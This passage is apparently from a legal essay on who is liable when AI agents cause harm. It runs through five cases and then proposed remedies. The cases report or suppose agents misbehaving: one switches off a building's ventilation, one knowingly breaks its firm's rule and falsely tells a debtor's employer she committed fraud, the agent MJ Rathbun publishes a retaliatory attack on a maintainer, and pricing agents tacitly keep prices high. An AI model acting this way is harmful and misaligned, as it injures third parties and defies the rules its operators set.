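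Both teams studied open models much weaker than the leading ones, so their results probably understate what current systems can do. The results show states that work like goals, but they provide much less evidence that systems choose their own ultimate goals, since nearly every goal came from the researchers. The distinction may not matter to the victim of an AI agent, because a system that only simulates a ruthless debt collector can still send real emails.

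### Five cases

Only one of these cases, the agent whose operator nobody could name, is real.

#### A harmful sub-goal

The landlord of a building in Fresno asked an AI agent to lower heating costs. The agent adopted a harmful sub-goal that nobody had asked for and switched off the building's ventilation.

All the definitions cover this agent. The landlord's instruction gave it a human-defined objective, which only the US federal definition requires, and it has the five abilities listed in China's Opinions on AI agents.

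The landlord and the developer are easy to find. In the EU, the tenant could claim from the developer if the software was defective, while in California and China she would usually have to prove that someone was careless. She would not have to show where the sub-goal came from in any of these places.

#### A rule the agent knew and broke

Suppose a debt-collection firm tells its AI agent never to contact a debtor's employer. The agent's working notes contain this rule, followed by a prediction that a message to the employer would bring in the money sooner. The agent then writes to a debtor's employer, falsely claiming that she has committed fraud, and she loses her job.

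The notes suggest that the agent broke the rule knowingly, but a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. For stronger evidence, an expert could apply the test from Kenton and colleagues by running copies of the agent in a simulation where messages to employers bring in no money. If the copies obey the rule there, the agent probably broke it for the money. The test requires good records. List supports a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's inputs and internal states as a flight recorder does.

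All the definitions still cover an agent that disobeys. Even the US federal definition applies, because this agent *can* work towards the firm's objectives while ignoring the firm's rules.

The firm cannot avoid liability by pointing to its rule, because American agency law treats a program that misbehaves as only a faulty instrument. How much the woman recovers depends on the type of claim. The EU's Product Liability Directive would not normally cover her lost salary. Data protection law is more useful to her. In the EU, the firm must compensate her for unlawful use of her data unless it proves it was not in any way responsible, and in China unless it proves it was not at fault. In the United States, she could sue for defamation, but a private person usually has to show that the defendant was at least careless about the truth. A federal statute also restricts debt collectors' contact with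 employers, but it has an exception for unintentional errors, so the agent's state of mind matters.

#### An operator nobody can find

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing graphs, rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then looked into his background and published an attack on his character, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers.

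In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes a 1,100-word text that the agent published eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. Shambaugh takes this pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It does show that nobody was typing the agent's messages, but a person could have told it beforehand to retaliate against anyone who got in its way. Shambaugh acknowledges this and finds both possibilities alarming.

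The operator came forward anonymously later that month. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that this person called the project a "social experiment" and had switched the agent between several AI models. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication and, according to The Decoder, apologised. The denial is weak evidence because the operator is anonymous and had good reason to deny involvement. The AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown.

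MJ Rathbun also posted a comment about responsibility, objecting that a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. But an operator can also shut the agent down.

All the definitions would cover the agent, but it is harder to say who has the legal duties. A hobbyist's experiment may fall under the AI Act's exception for personal use, so even an operator who came forward might have no duties as a deployer. The Product Liability Directive does not cover damage to reputation or free software supplied outside a business. California bars defendants from blaming the AI, but that helps only if there is a defendant in court.

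A defamation claim against the operator would still be possible. American courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and then demand account records from the companies that hold them, which here might include the code-hosting site and the model providers. Chinese platforms must verify their users' identities, which would make an operator there easier to trace. Finding the operator therefore often depends on money, and few volunteers would pay for a lawsuit just to identify the defendant.

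#### Nine agents and one price

Nine petrol stations in a town each use a pricing agent from a different company. Each owner tells their agent to earn as much as possible. Within a few weeks, every agent has learned that the other stations match its price cuts within minutes, so a cut gains no customers. Prices settle ten cents higher than before, although the agents never exchange a message.

Each agent probably passes the test from Kenton and colleagues, because it would cut its price if the others did not follow. The nine together do not form a group agent. List reserves group agency for collectives whose behaviour nobody can explain without attributing goals to the group, and here the agents' nine separate goals explain the price.

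The definitions cover each of the nine agents but not the combination of them, which nobody built or sold. Competition law in the EU, the US and China prohibits agreements between competitors, and EU law also prohibits looser "concerted practices". But the station owners have agreed on nothing, and software cannot legally make an agreement of its own, so the motorists are unlikely to get their money back. If one company had supplied all nine agents and pooled the stations' data, a court might have found an agreement in the stations' contracts with that company.

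This gap existed before AI. Gas station owners who watch each other's signs and keep prices high usually break no law either, as long as each decides alone. AI agents could make the practice more common because they can watch every sign all day. They don't need goals of their own to do this, since each does what its owner asked.

#### A company with nobody in it

The retired teacher in Boise dies, and her relatives do not know about the garden-tool company she let an agent run. The agent keeps ordering stock, paying suppliers and filing the annual report. A year later, a hedge trimmer the company imported injures a customer.

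The definitions still cover the agent, and the company, as a legal person, can owe duties as a seller, importer or deployer. The customer can sue the company and will probably win, since nobody will defend the case. She can then collect from the company's bank account, but if the agent has spent most of the money on stock and advertising, she will get only part of what she is owed.

Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), explains that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. Rajagopalan is concerned with AI agents that act without legal status, sometimes with no identifiable human behind them, as MJ Rathbun did. The teacher's company, by contrast, has legal status but no officeholder.

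Company law puts some limits on an AI system running a company without people. Under a model statute that many American states follow, a limited liability company normally has to close after ninety days without a member. The managing director of a German limited company must be a human being, and every Chinese company needs a legal representative. But someone has to notice that the person is gone, and officials have little reason to check a company that files its paperwork on time.

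| Case | Do the EU, US and Chinese definitions cover the system? | Who bears the duties? | Is the victim paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation agent | Yes | The developer and the landlord | Probably in the EU, elsewhere usually only if someone was careless |
| Debt-collection agent | Yes, even though it disobeys | Mainly the firm | Probably in the EU and China, less certainly in the US |
| MJ Rathbun | Yes | The operator, though perhaps not as a deployer under the AI Act | Not unless somebody identifies the operator |
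| Nine pricing agents | Each one, but not the combination | Nine owners, none of whom broke a rule | Probably not |
| Company with nobody in it | Yes | The company | Only as far as its money goes |

The definitions work well here because they are broad enough to cover a system whatever goal it pursues. In the last three cases, however, that breadth does not give the victims a useful defendant. The person in the MJ Rathbun case is unidentified, the nine named people in the pricing case did nothing unlawful, and the company in the Boise case has no people. Widening the definition of AI would not help any of these victims.

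Whether victims are paid also depends more on finding the system's owner than on whether the system has genuine agency. The ventilation agent and the debt-collection agent come closest to pursuing goals of their own, yet their victims have the best chance of being paid because both agents belong to companies that are easy to find. A very simple program could cause the same trouble as MJ Rathbun if its owner stayed anonymous.

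### Wrongs that require intent

The debt-collection case is harder in the United States because of a rule about intent. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids most contact with a debtor's employer, but a collector can avoid liability by showing that the violation was "not intentional" and resulted from a genuine error despite reasonable precautions. A firm would struggle to use this defence if a human employee had knowingly broken the rule. If an AI agent broke it, the firm could argue that software has no intentions in law and that its managers intended to comply. A court might reply that a calculated breach is not an error, but it would then have to treat the agent's calculation like a person's.

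Many other wrongs depend on a state of mind. Fraud generally requires knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is, and the American computer-crime statute that Amazon used against Perplexity applies to intentional access. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, give free speech, copyright and criminal law as further examples. They warn that where liability depends on intention, people could gain immunity by using AI.

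Someone who tells an AI agent to defraud pensioners is guilty of fraud, just as if she had written the letters herself. The case is harder when no human planned the wrongdoing. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts weigh a set of factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a person. Attribution, in a phrase from the paper quoted by the law firm Jones Walker, "can operate without status". A judge could then find that the debt-collection agent broke the rule intentionally and deny the firm its defence.

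Holding a person liable based on an AI agent's intentions seems fair when the consequence is paying damages. Employers already pay for some deliberate wrongs by their employees, even wrongs they had forbidden. It would be unfair in a criminal court, because convicting a manager of fraud based on the agent's intentions would punish her for a state of mind she never had.

Punishing the agent itself makes little sense at present. List argues that a system is fit to be held responsible only if it can make moral judgements and act on them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls its choices. A dog can act intentionally but cannot make moral judgements, and the experiments of 2026 did not test whether a language model can. In some cases, then, an agent will do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and there will be nobody to convict. That is more tolerable than leaving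 victims uncompensated, provided companies cannot deliberately use such agents to commit crimes.

List would go further and allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. For now, that means human or corporate representatives.

### Remedies that do not make the agent a person

Electronic personhood would add little in these cases, because the agent would still need money to pay with and a human to represent it. Several other proposals would change the agent's legal status less or not at all.

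#### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards under which a court would compare what the agent did with what a reasonable person would have done in its place. The people who design, deploy and use the agent would be responsible for the result.

This works well for the debt-collection agent. No reasonable collector tells an employer, without evidence, that a debtor is a fraudster, so the firm would have to pay regardless of what its managers intended. It also works for the ventilation agent. A reasonable caretaker does not switch off the ventilation in an occupied building where that could be dangerous, so the tenant would no longer need to identify a person who was careless.

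The standard is harder to set for tasks that people never do. No human trader reviews thousands of prices a second, so there may be no ordinary practice to compare an agent with. The approach also does not help Shambaugh, who already knows that the attack was unreasonable but does not know whom to sue. The pricing agents probably meet the standard, since a reasonable station owner also watches competitors' prices.

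#### Legal duties for AI agents

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves, and that developers should build agents that comply with those duties. It focuses mainly on agents that can do computer work as well as human experts, which will be able to do many things that would be illegal if a human did them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that such an agent would be a legal actor that has duties but not the full rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado finds something similar in Spanish law, which, for example, treats an inheritance as a taxpayer before anyone has accepted it, although the inheritance is not a legal person.

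A legislature that did this would break with the tool assumption, at least in form. An agent could then commit a legal wrong, and a court could hold its operator vicariously liable for it. That would help the debtor, and it would help the tenant in Fresno if the agent had a duty of care.

The proposal is less convincing as a way of controlling the agent. A legal duty can guide an agent only if its developers have trained it to put the law before its task. The debt-collection agent broke a clear rule because doing so was profitable, and it might break a statute for the same reason. Laws are also vaguer than most instructions. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, put the technology first when explaining the term. That seems the right order, because legal duties for agents that cannot reliably follow them would mostly make operators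 pay.

An operator like MJ Rathbun's could also choose an agent without such training. The pricing agents would need no retraining, since they may already be following the law.

#### Identifiers

Shambaugh's own proposal fits his case better. On The Shamblog, he calls for rules that identify AI agents and tie them to their owners, make operators liable, and require platforms to enforce this. China is already building a register of agents. If the code-hosting site had accepted only agents with verified owners, Shambaugh would have known whom to complain to.

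The identifier's usefulness depends on what it refers to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, since new tools or a new model can change what it does. MJ Rathbun's operator kept changing the model, so a code for the model would have identified only part of the agent, and only until the next change. A code for the person or company running the agent would have stayed valid through those changes.

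An operator can evade identifiers by having the agent pose as a human, and platforms can prevent that only by checking everyone's identity, which would end anonymity for people too. Identifiers also do little for the customer in Boise, because the register would give her the name of the company, which she already knows, or of a woman who has died.

#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is the best remedy for that customer. If anyone running an agent that can trade or spend money had to insure it, the policy would pay even if the company's account was empty. If the insurer required a human to renew the policy each year, it might also be the first to notice that the teacher had died. List suggests that society could require assets, guarantees or insurance for AI systems in high-stakes settings, and expects strict liability to lead owners to buy insurance even without such a requirement.

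Liability insurance normally pays only if the policyholder is liable, so the tenant in Fresno would still need a strict liability rule or an objective standard before the landlord's or developer's insurer had to pay her. Policies also tend to exclude harm that the policyholder causes deliberately. That exclusion should not apply to the debt-collection firm as long as the agent's intentions are not attributed to the firm. If courts began to attribute them, as Gervais and Nay propose, insurers might refuse to pay, and the debtor could end up worse off. A legislature that adopts both measures should therefore make clear that the attribution does not affect insurance.

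Shambaugh would need more than compulsory insurance, because someone who hides from the law is unlikely to have bought a policy. A compensation fund, like those for victims of unidentified drivers, could pay for harm by unidentified agents. But damage to a reputation is much harder to price than a broken leg, and people might be tempted to blame an AI agent for attacks by human enemies, or to stage attacks on themselves.

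None of this helps the motorists, because the nine owners owe nothing and an insurer would therefore have nothing to pay. A legislature would have to change what is lawful, for example by forbidding pricing software that reacts to a competitor's price within minutes. The station owners could comply with such a rule, and the authorities would know whom to fine if they did not.
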